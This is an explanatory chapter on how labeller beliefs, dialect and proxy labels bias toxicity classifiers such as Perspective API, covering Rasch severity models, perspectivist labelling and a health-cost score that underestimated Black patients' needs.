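A *toxicity classifier* learns from human labels to flag rude, abusive or hateful text. The labellers usually read posts that other people wrote, so their beliefs enter the data only through the labels, whereas SNLI's crowd workers left traces in the text they wrote. For years the standard classifier was Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1.

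*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card et al., 2019) compared Perspective's scores for sentences in general American English and in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as equally harmless, scored 95%. This pair shows that the wording affects the score, but it doesn't show why. Perspective could have learned this from labellers who misunderstood the dialect, or from comments in which "ass" was part of an insult.

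### False alarms on African American English

Sap and colleagues looked for the source of the problem in two collections of Twitter posts that crowd workers had labelled. They used a program to estimate, from the words in each post, how likely the post was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection (24,783 posts) and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the second (99,996 posts).

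They then trained a neural network on each collection and compared its errors on dialect posts with its errors on "white-aligned" posts, whose words the program associates with white Americans.

| | Dialect posts | White-aligned posts |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection: wrongly passed as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| First collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
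| Second collection: wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: wrongly passed as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Second collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on dialect posts, yet it flagged 46.3% of those that the labellers had not called offensive. It misclassified only 5.7% of all dialect posts, so those not labelled offensive made up at most 5.7 / 46.3, or 12%, of them. Because about nine in ten dialect posts were labelled offensive, recognising the dialect helped to predict the label, much as recognising Mount Sinai's X-rays helped to predict pneumonia.

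The table also counts errors against the workers' labels, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher, as in the example of dialect D.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on millions of other posts. The first classifier gave dialect posts an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned posts. For users who had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. These comparisons don't require labels for the new posts, but they do rely on the researchers' stated assumption that the average post is equally toxic in both dialects.

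### The same gap in five datasets

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found similar gaps after training a simpler classifier on each of five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. Davidson and colleagues tested the classifiers on posts by users who wrote mostly in words associated with either Black or white Americans. The table shows one category from each collection.

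| Who labelled the training data | Category | Black-aligned posts flagged | White-aligned posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (16,849 posts) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Activists (6,909 posts) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowd workers (24,783 posts) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers (20,360 posts) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowd workers (91,951 posts) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

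The activists were feminists and anti-racists chosen for their expertise, but the classifier trained on their labels still flagged Black-aligned posts about twice as often.

Davidson and colleagues then compared only posts that contained the same word. One such word, a spelling of the n-word that African Americans typically use without insult, appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned posts and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among posts with this word, most gaps between the two groups were smaller, and a few reversed. The two classifiers trained on crowd workers' labels put over 99% of these posts in one of their hateful, offensive or abusive categories, whichever group had written them. They behaved like the classifier that flags dialect D's misunderstood expression wherever it occurs, and most of the harm fell on the people who use the word most.

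Words like this explain only part of the overall gap. The researchers also tested the b-word, which appeared in 1.7% of Black-aligned posts and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. Flagging every post with either word would add about 3.3 percentage points to the gap. The classifier trained on 24,783 posts had a gap of 13.8 points, counting both offensive and hateful posts. The rest could come from other words, harmless features of the dialect or a real difference in how often people post abuse. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent labels to separate these explanations.

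### Telling the labellers about the dialect

Comparing error rates doesn't show what causes the difference, because the two groups of posts differ in many ways. They contain different words, and the people who built the datasets had often searched for posts containing particular terms, so their sample of each dialect may be unrepresentative. Sap and colleagues therefore varied what labellers knew while keeping the posts the same.

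The researchers drew 1,351 posts from their two collections and recruited three sets of crowd workers. The first set saw only the posts. The second also saw each post's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each set judged every post, answering "no", "maybe" or "yes" to whether it offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The table shows the mean scores for posts in African American English, with these answers counted as 0, 0.5 and 1.

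| What the workers had to consider | "Yes, it could offend someone" | Mean score | "Yes, it offends me" | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 42.5% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Its dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the scores for whether a post could offend anyone, but only the prompt about race significantly reduced the scores for whether it offended the workers themselves.

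The three sets of workers judged the same posts, so neither the posts nor how they were collected can explain the change in labels. The training procedure can't explain it either, because no classifier was involved. If the sets of workers were otherwise alike, the instructions changed the labels. This shows that part of the cause lies in the labelling, which a comparison of error rates could not show.

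The experiment does not show which labels were right. Workers who knew the dialect may have understood the posts better, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. Asking workers to explain what each post meant could help distinguish these explanations. The wording of the question mattered more than the information about dialect. Among workers who saw only the posts, the mean was 0.55 for "could offend anyone" and 0.33 for "offends me", so a dataset's maker can change the labels considerably by choosing one question over the other.

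### Labellers' attitudes

Three of the same researchers then studied what labellers believe. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), they asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords but fitted neither category. Participants then answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, traditional values and support for free speech even when it is offensive.

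The table shows how strongly some of these attitudes correlated with the ratings. A dash means that there was no significant correlation.

| Labeller's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated racist | Dialect posts rated racist | Vulgar posts rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.574 | 0.089 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.528 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.467 | – | – |
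| Conservative politics | −0.441 | 0.076 (just short of significance) | 0.171 |
| Traditional values | −0.237 | – | 0.252 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other. Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in labellers' racism ratings for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the dialect posts. The evidence that such beliefs lead labellers to miss racism is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they lead labellers to condemn dialect.

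The first correlation may be partly due to the similarity between the questionnaire and the posts. The scale measured resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality, and one post complained that there was no white history month. People who share that complaint are unlikely to call it racist. The result matters just as much to anyone hiring labellers, but the correlation may be lower for other kinds of posts.

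Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, although the researchers had expected them to. With only five such posts and about 80 Black participants, the study could have missed a small difference. Still, it gives no reason to think that recruiting Black labellers would be enough to correct the labels on dialect posts.

A second study resembled ordinary labelling more closely. Its 173 labellers rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rating each one. Labellers with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Conservatives rated dialect posts as more offensive and more racist, and the link between conservatism and ratings of racism was especially strong for posts containing the reclaimed spelling of the n-word.

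### Whose ratings Perspective follows

If labellers' attitudes influence their labels, a classifier may agree more with some labellers than with others. Sap and colleagues tested this on Perspective with the 571 posts. For each attitude, they split the labellers into those above and those below the average, then compared how well Perspective's scores correlated with each group's ratings:

Δr = r(Perspective, high group) − r(Perspective, low group)

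Perspective's scores for the anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of labellers high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of labellers low in them. The difference of 0.12 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

They suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as labellers with racist beliefs do. A correlation can't establish this, because it doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If Perspective's score for every post were 0.2 lower, both correlations would stay the same. A group's correlation can also be low because its members nearly all agree. If the labellers low in racist beliefs gave almost every anti-Black post the highest rating, their ratings would vary too little to correlate strongly with any system's scores. To test for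 underestimation, an auditor would have to convert the scores and ratings to a common scale and compare their levels.

The results for dialect posts were statistically clearer. Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of labellers who believe there is one correct way to use English (Δr = 0.14, p = 0.003) and of those with traditional values (Δr = 0.10, p = 0.030). They also correlated slightly more with white labellers' ratings than with Black labellers', but this difference was not significant (Δr = 0.08, p = 0.07). We can't tell from these figures how the differences arose, because the 173 labellers had not supplied Perspective's training data.

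### Stereotypes in labels and in classifiers

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) tried to trace stereotypes from labellers to a trained model. It first asked 857 Americans to rate eight social groups for warmth and competence, then to label 56 posts that mentioned these groups. People gave posts about a group 3% more "hate speech" labels for each extra point of competence on an eight-point scale. Warmth made no significant difference.

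The researchers then studied 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 trained research assistants had labelled. They had no questionnaires from these labellers, so they estimated stereotypes from *word vectors*, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. A group's competence score was the average similarity between its name and 192 words for competence, and they calculated its warmth score in the same way. The labellers disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores. A classifier trained on their majority labels also produced more false alarms and more misses on those posts.

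This shows that labellers' disagreements and classifiers' errors fall on the same groups, but not that the classifier learned its stereotypes from the labellers. The word vectors came from Wikipedia, so they reflect how people write about a group, not what the 18 labellers thought of it. The classifier was a version of BERT, which had learned from a large body of text before it received any labels, so it could have learned the same associations from that text. Another, simpler explanation is that a classifier makes more errors wherever its training labels are inconsistent.

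### The same posts with different labellers

A cleaner test is to train the same model twice on the same posts, using labels from different people each time. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) did this with 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. The posts came from a collection of machine-generated statements, and a language model had added comments before and after 4,302 of them. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders rated whether it would be toxic to that group.

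Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where insiders saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that insiders saw.

The researchers then trained copies of the language model Llama 3.1 on different labels and scored them against insiders' labels on 669 other posts.

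| Labels used for training | Accuracy against insiders' labels |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| Insiders' | 75.2% |

The model trained on insiders' labels correctly classified about 19 more test posts than the one trained on outsiders' labels. Only the labels differed, so this is direct evidence that the choice of labeller affects the classifier, though the effect is small enough that chance may account for some of it. The model trained on insiders' labels correctly classified two more posts than the one trained on majority labels. Most of the improvement came from training on this collection at all, regardless of who labelled it.

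The test also favours the model trained on insiders' labels, because it counts insiders' answers as correct. If it had used outsiders' answers instead, the ranking might have reversed. Suvarna and colleagues argue that insiders should set the standard, which is reasonable when the question is what harms their group. But insiders also disagree with one another, and researchers dispute whether to treat such disagreement as error or information.

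Existing systems did poorly against the insiders' labels. Perspective matched them on 58.6% of posts, OpenAI's moderation service on 63.6%, and Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, on 68.7%. About 60% of the posts in the collection were not toxic, so a system that labelled every post non-toxic would have done about as well as Perspective.

### Current moderation models

Many newer moderation systems are language models that judge whether a text violates a written policy. Audits of these systems have found many of the errors found in older classifiers, although the newer systems may seem less dependent on labellers because changing a policy is much easier than relabelling a dataset.

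*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with over five million queries. The services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too many replies that opposed hate, and they missed hate that was phrased indirectly.

In November 2026, Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation models, four general language models and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory sense. The researchers measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

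κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A system that flags every post scores 0, however many of the posts are derogatory. Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system, and the highest was only 0.04. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged all the reclaimed posts as harmful, though its makers designed it for conversations with chatbots, not social media.

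For the systems that accept instructions, Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to those instructions. This helped some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most. Its score for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the gain came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds.

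The comparison between people and models was slightly uneven because the community labellers were told to assume that the author belonged to the community, while systems such as WildGuard and Perspective received only the post. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, information about the author changed people's labels. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the systems' lack of this information, and an audit that measures only agreement can't separate this from the effects of what they learned in training.

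An audit that compares false-alarm rates between groups also has to count the harmful posts that the system missed, as a study of other languages shows. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmful posts and harmless ones that resembled them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two kinds less well than an individual native speaker did. A system could raise the fewest false alarms in the language it handled worst, because it flagged little in that language, harmful or not. An auditor who compared only false alarms would conclude that the system treated speakers of that language best.

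### Auditing Perspective after it closes

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its influence will last longer, because researchers used it to build and test other systems. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers had used it to filter training text for language models in 29 of these papers, and to evaluate such models in 61. If a filter removes harmless posts in African American English, the resulting model is trained on less of the dialect. Evaluating that model with Perspective would not reveal the loss, because the scores contain the same error.

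Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without recording each version. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. An audit from one year may therefore not describe the system people used the next year.

Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment required it to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but its instructions to labellers required only one of the two. Jigsaw did not document who the labellers were. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure how much Perspective over-flags dialect but can't establish whether the labellers, their instructions or the texts they saw caused it.

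Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts to preserve some of the evidence. Researchers can compare these scores with ratings from new groups of labellers, as Sap and colleagues did. But once the service closes, they won't be able to edit one word in a sentence and see how the score changes.

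## Estimating each labeller's severity in hate-speech ratings

If labellers' beliefs influence how readily they call a comment hateful, the comment's label depends partly on who read it. Essay marks have the same problem because some examiners are stricter than others. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, estimate each examiner's strictness and adjust the marks. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to social media comments for the Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley.

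### Ten questions about each comment

Most hate-speech datasets record a single choice per labeller, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Kennedy and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast that offers only "hot" or "cold". They wanted a scale that ran from supportive comments, through neutral ones, to calls for genocide, so they split hate speech into ten questions, most with five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

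| What the question asks about | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | −2.62 |
| Disrespect | −2.26 |
| Attacking or defending a group | −1.10 |
| Insult | −0.94 |
| Calling a group inferior | −0.51 |
| Dehumanising a group | 0.61 |
| Humiliation | 0.63 |
| Hate speech (yes, no or unclear) | 0.86 |
| Call for violence | 2.22 |
| Call for genocide | 3.11 |

A question's difficulty is how hateful a comment has to be before labellers tend to give it a high rating on that question. Many labellers will call a mildly hostile comment disrespectful, but few will say that it calls for genocide. The estimated difficulties were consistent with the researchers' expectations, which is some evidence of construct validity.

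### The faceted Rasch model

The difficulties come from a *faceted Rasch model*, which treats the comment, the question and the labeller as separate influences, or facets, on each rating. For comment *n*, question *i* and labeller *j*, it gives the log-odds of answer *k* against the answer one step below it:

log(p<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>k</sub>

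Here θ<sub>n</sub> is the comment's hatefulness, δ<sub>i</sub> is the question's difficulty and α<sub>j</sub> is the labeller's *severity*. The threshold τ<sub>k</sub> allows some steps between answers to be harder than others. For example, moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" can be harder than moving from "neutral" to "agree".

The word "severity" is confusing here because a labeller with high severity is less likely to call a comment hateful. A severe examiner gives low marks, and in this project a low mark means "not hateful".

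If a yes-or-no question has a difficulty and a threshold of 0, and a comment has a hatefulness of 0, then for a labeller with a severity of −1 the log-odds of "yes" are 0 − 0 − (−1) − 0 = 1. The odds are e<sup>1</sup>, or 2.72 to 1, so the probability is 73%. For a labeller with a severity of +1, the log-odds are −1 and the probability is 27%. Even though neither labeller is careless, they will disagree on 61% of such comments if they answer independently.

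The model uses the severities to adjust the comments' scores. Suppose many labellers with a severity of −1 read one comment, many with a severity of +1 read another, and 73% of each group say "yes". A simple count would treat the comments as equally hateful. The model gives the first comment a score of 0 and the second a score of 2, because the second received the same share of "yes" answers from labellers who say "yes" less readily.

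### Linking the labellers

This adjustment requires labellers to rate some of the same comments. If two people have no comments in common and one gives higher ratings, the difference could come from the person or the comments. Kennedy and colleagues recruited 11,143 labellers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each of them 26 comments. Twenty came from a pool of about 50,000 YouTube, Twitter and Reddit comments, each assigned to four labellers. The other six came from a small reference set whose comments received 500 to 1,200 ratings each. These shared comments connected the ratings in a single network.

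Fewer than 1% of online comments are hate speech, so the researchers used a preliminary model to select more comments likely to be hateful or supportive. They didn't search for slurs because that would have made it easier for a classifier to use slurs as a shortcut.

### Which labellers to drop

Because labellers with different severities should disagree, low agreement is not a sign of poor work in this model. Kennedy and colleagues instead checked whether each labeller's answers were about as predictable as the model expected, using a statistic called *infit*:

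infit = sum of (actual answer − expected answer)² / sum of the expected variances

Suppose the model gives a labeller a 90% chance of saying "yes" to each of ten comments. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the expected answer is 0.9 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per comment, or 0.9 in total. With nine "yes" answers and one "no", the squared differences add up to 9 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.9, equal to the total variance, so the infit is 1. Three "no" answers raise it to 2.8, which suggests random clicking. Ten "yes" answers lower it to 0.11, which can mean the labeller gave the same answer regardless of the comment.

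The researchers dropped labellers with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37. They also dropped those who saw a mention of a social group in fewer than 20% of their comments, because the reference comments alone made up 23% of them. These two checks removed 24% of the labellers. After further checks, including for location, speed and extreme severity, 7,619 remained.

A high infit shows that a labeller's answers were surprising, but not why. The labeller may have been careless, or may speak dialect D and have rated comments in D as harmless when most others rated them as hateful. Dropping the D speaker would make the remaining ratings more consistent but remove some of the best evidence about D.

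The final scores were highly reliable (0.94, where 1 is perfect). In the reference set, average scores rose with each level of hatefulness the researchers defined in advance, but they differed little between hostile and dehumanising comments, or between calls for violence and calls for genocide.

### Training a classifier on the scores

Kennedy and colleagues then trained language models to predict a comment's score from its text. One version predicted the score directly. Another received the labeller's severity as an extra input, predicted that person's answers to the ten questions, and converted the answers into a score. The second version is easier to interpret because users can see whether a high score came from insults or from calls for violence.

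On held-out comments, both versions' predictions correlated with the Rasch scores at about 0.84, compared with 0.66 for Perspective's toxicity score. Perspective's lower correlation is unsurprising because Jigsaw had not designed it to predict this scale. The Rasch scores came from the same pool of labellers as the training data, so the correlation of 0.84 does not show whether the adjustment removed the labellers' mistakes.

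### Labellers who judge one group differently

The model gives each labeller a single severity, which cannot describe someone who is harsh only on comments in one dialect. For example, if every comment has a true hatefulness of 0 and half are in dialect D, the best-fitting severity for a labeller who says "yes" to 88% of the comments in D and 50% of the others is −0.80.

| | "Yes" in D | "Yes" elsewhere |
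|---|---|---|
| The labeller's actual answers | 88% | 50% |
| Model with one severity, −0.80 | 69% | 69% |
| Model with severity −1 and an adjustment of +1 in D and −1 elsewhere | 88% | 50% |

Correcting this labeller's answers for a severity of −0.80 would give an estimated hatefulness of 1.2 for comments in D and −0.8 for the rest. The correction is too small for D and too large elsewhere.

Psychometricians call this pattern *differential rater functioning*. They model it with an interaction term, β<sub>jm</sub>, which adjusts labeller *j*'s severity for comments of type *m*:

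log(p<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>k</sub> + β<sub>jm</sub>

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, looked for differences in each labeller's severity in the Berkeley ratings, grouping comments by the people discussed rather than by dialect. They estimated two severities for each of 4,276 labellers, one for comments about Black people and one for comments about white people. For the median Black labeller, the odds of a higher rating were 1.42 times as great for a comment about Black people as for an equally hateful one about white people. For the median white labeller, the ratio was 0.97. Labellers' political views also made a clear difference.

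When Sachdeva and colleagues fitted interaction terms for individual labellers, most did not differ significantly from zero. This is weak evidence that those labellers treated both kinds of comment alike, because there were only about six relevant comments per labeller on average. A model with one term for each pair of labeller group and target group had more data per term. It showed that labellers tended to give higher ratings to comments about their own racial group. The evidence for this tendency was strong for Black and white labellers and weaker for Asian and Middle Eastern labellers, and the effect was not statistically significant for Latino labellers.

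Other studies suggest that one severity per labeller is too simple. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave each participant in their study of stereotypes eight Rasch scores, one for each social group in the posts. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analysed 44,813 of the Berkeley ratings, all for comments about people of colour. White labellers gave slightly higher ratings on average, but the wording that predicted a high rating differed with the labeller's race. Labellers of colour were more sensitive to material that depends on context, such as arguments in Spanish within a community.

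The model also assumes that each question is equally difficult for everyone. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that labellers' patterns of answers to a set of hate-speech questions differed with age and personality. A single severity can't express this either, because it shifts all of a labeller's answers by the same amount.

### A bias that all labellers share

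Interaction terms compare labellers with one another, so they can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose a comment in D has a true hatefulness of −1, and every labeller misunderstands it in a way that adds 2 to the log-odds of a higher rating. The ratings will be exactly those that a comment with a hatefulness of 1 would receive from labellers who understood it:

(−1) − δ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>k</sub> + 2 = 1 − δ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>k</sub>

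The model therefore gives the comment a score of 1. Its fit statistics will still be good and its reliability high.

The project's website could have caused such a bias. To help labellers who didn't know certain slurs, it underlined them and displayed a note that the word might be a slur against a particular group. If the note led everyone to rate a reclaimed slur as more hateful, the comment's score would have included the whole increase.

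A shared bias is easier to detect if it affects some questions more than others. Kennedy and colleagues suggest testing whether labellers rate comments in a dialect as more disrespectful than their answers to the other questions would predict. If they do, the labellers might be biased, or the comments might really be disrespectful without being hateful in other ways. People who speak the dialect could help decide between these explanations.

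### Disagreement as error

The Rasch model assumes that each comment has one true position on the scale. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces a similar assumption to Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which estimates a single true label for each item and each labeller's error rates.

There are good reasons to treat at least some disagreement as error. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which individual labellers gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time, which differences in values between people can't explain. Some labellers also rush to earn more. And because a moderator has to keep or remove each comment, adjusting for severity makes the decision depend less on which labellers read it.

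Models of labeller error can also use traits that labellers share, such as native language or gender. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) starts with a set of Wikipedia comments that had about ten labels each. Among comments labelled by both groups, native English speakers called 16.9% toxic and non-native speakers called 11.8% toxic. Women called 16.4% toxic and men 12.1%.

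The GroupAnno model gives each labeller a *sensitivity*, the chance of labelling a truly toxic comment as toxic, and a *specificity*, the chance of labelling a harmless one as harmless. Each is the sum of an overall average, an effect for each of the person's demographic groups and an individual difference. The group effects help most when a labeller has rated only a few comments. Training starts from the share of labellers who called each comment toxic. It then alternates between estimating the labellers' error rates and updating the probable true labels, while training a classifier on the text.

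The update follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the classifier gives a comment a 50% chance of being toxic. Labeller A uses the label freely (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.6), while labeller B uses it sparingly (0.6 and 0.95). If A says "toxic" and B says "harmless", the probability that the comment is toxic becomes

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 49%

If B says "toxic" and A says "harmless", it becomes 67%. A majority vote would treat both cases as a tie.

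In one simulation with built-in group differences, GroupAnno recovered 92.5% of the true labels, compared with 91.1% for a similar model without groups and 71.6% for majority vote. On real toxicity data, the classifier's accuracy was 96.2% with groups and 95.8% without, so most of the benefit came from modelling individuals. GroupAnno is also vulnerable to shared bias. If most labellers misunderstand dialect D, its initial estimates will favour their labels. The few who understand D will then appear to miss toxic comments, and their "harmless" labels will count for less.

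### Disagreement as a point of view

*Perspectivism* is the view that some concepts have no single right label, so a dataset should preserve the different judgements and a model should learn to predict them. It is most persuasive when people understand a comment equally well but disagree about whether it is offensive. If 60% of labellers find a joke harmless and 40% find it degrading, using the majority label discards the minority's judgement, and an average score may not match anyone's reaction.

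The ratings provide some support for this. Black labellers rated one comment that insulted a Black woman as more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than white labellers did, but the two groups largely agreed on how violent it was. Random clicking is unlikely to produce such a specific difference. Sachdeva and colleagues call these differences "sensitivities" instead of biases, because there is no agreed standard to measure a bias against.

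Perspectivist models can have a separate output for each labeller, or represent each labeller by a list of numbers learned from their ratings. Jury Learning predicts how the members of a panel would vote, but a developer must first choose the panel's make-up, for example half women and half men. Xu and Jurgens note that fairness evaluations in this field mostly describe differences between groups and do not establish which treatment would be fair.

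Asking labellers to rate the same comments again some weeks later would help separate random error from stable differences. But a stable difference can also be a mistake, since a labeller who doesn't know dialect D may misread the same expression every time. Treating those ratings as a valid perspective would keep the error in the labels.

In the Berkeley project, Kennedy and colleagues call a labeller's severity a bias and subtract it. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), from the same project, describes the same number as a summary of the labeller's perspective, which a model can use to predict how a particular kind of labeller would rate a comment.

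### Do demographics predict individual ratings?

Recent results suggest that demographic data only slightly improve a model's predictions of how someone new would rate a comment. Such data would help more if people's ratings closely reflected their social groups.

*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) measured the effect of adding demographic information on the Berkeley data, using a test set whose comments and labellers did not appear in the training set. For trained models, adding demographics changed the AUC by between −0.001 and +0.006, from about 0.86. For language models that received the same information in a prompt, without training on the task, the AUC changed by between −0.022 and +0.018.

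On POPQUORN, a smaller dataset deliberately filled with disputed comments, the changes for trained models ranged from −0.002 to +0.075. The largest gain raised a weak model from 0.614 to 0.690, still below the 0.717 that another model reached from the text alone. The same 262 labellers appeared in both the training and test sets, so a model could have used a combination of demographic details to identify individual labellers.

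Cai and Zafarani got more consistent gains by letting demographics influence the output mainly when the model's prediction from the text was uncertain. This helped most on disputed comments but sometimes made predictions worse on comments where everyone agreed.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reports a much larger effect on a subset of the Berkeley data. The F1 score was 0.415 for a text-only model and 0.725 for one that also used demographics. But the text-only model was trained on majority labels, so the two models differed in more than demographics. At least 2,262 of the 2,263 labellers in the test set were also in the training set. When RoBERTa replaced the other language model used to represent the text, the corresponding scores were 0.702 and 0.710, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. On a second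 dataset, about toxic comments, the gain with RoBERTa was clearer, from 0.613 to 0.645.

Cai and Zafarani also cite two 2025 studies that found small gains or none, one by Orlikowski and others and one by Sorensen and others. A real difference between groups can be of little use for predicting individuals if people within each group vary widely. Severity varied widely among both the Black and the white labellers whom Sachdeva and colleagues compared. A person's own ratings may be more informative. Zhang and Çöltekin describe research by Kanclerz and others in which predictions that used even a few of a labeller's ratings of controversial texts were significantly better than a general model's.

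## A health-need score trained on medical costs

The Rasch model adjusts for labellers by comparing them with one another, so it can't help when all the labels come from a single source. This is common, because developers often take their labels from an institution's records. For example, health insurers record what each patient's treatment cost, and developers have used these costs to train programs that estimate how much care patients need. Cost is then a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target concept.

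*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial health-need score that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million Americans a year. The score predicted a patient's total medical costs in the next year from one year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race.

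### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

To measure need without using costs, Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions.

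| Compared at the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the next year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

By their definition, a score *R* is unbiased with respect to an outcome *Y* if patients with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups:

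E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The score roughly passes if *Y* is cost, but it fails if *Y* is the number of chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

A score can predict costs accurately but misjudge need if the same illness costs different amounts for Black and white patients. Suppose each condition costs $2,000 a year for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will both cost $8,000, so a perfect cost predictor gives them the same score. Predicting costs more accurately doesn't fix this error, and testing the score on costs from another hospital with the same difference doesn't reveal it.

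In the real data, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This suggests they got less routine care and more care in a crisis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors, but do not measure how much each contributed.

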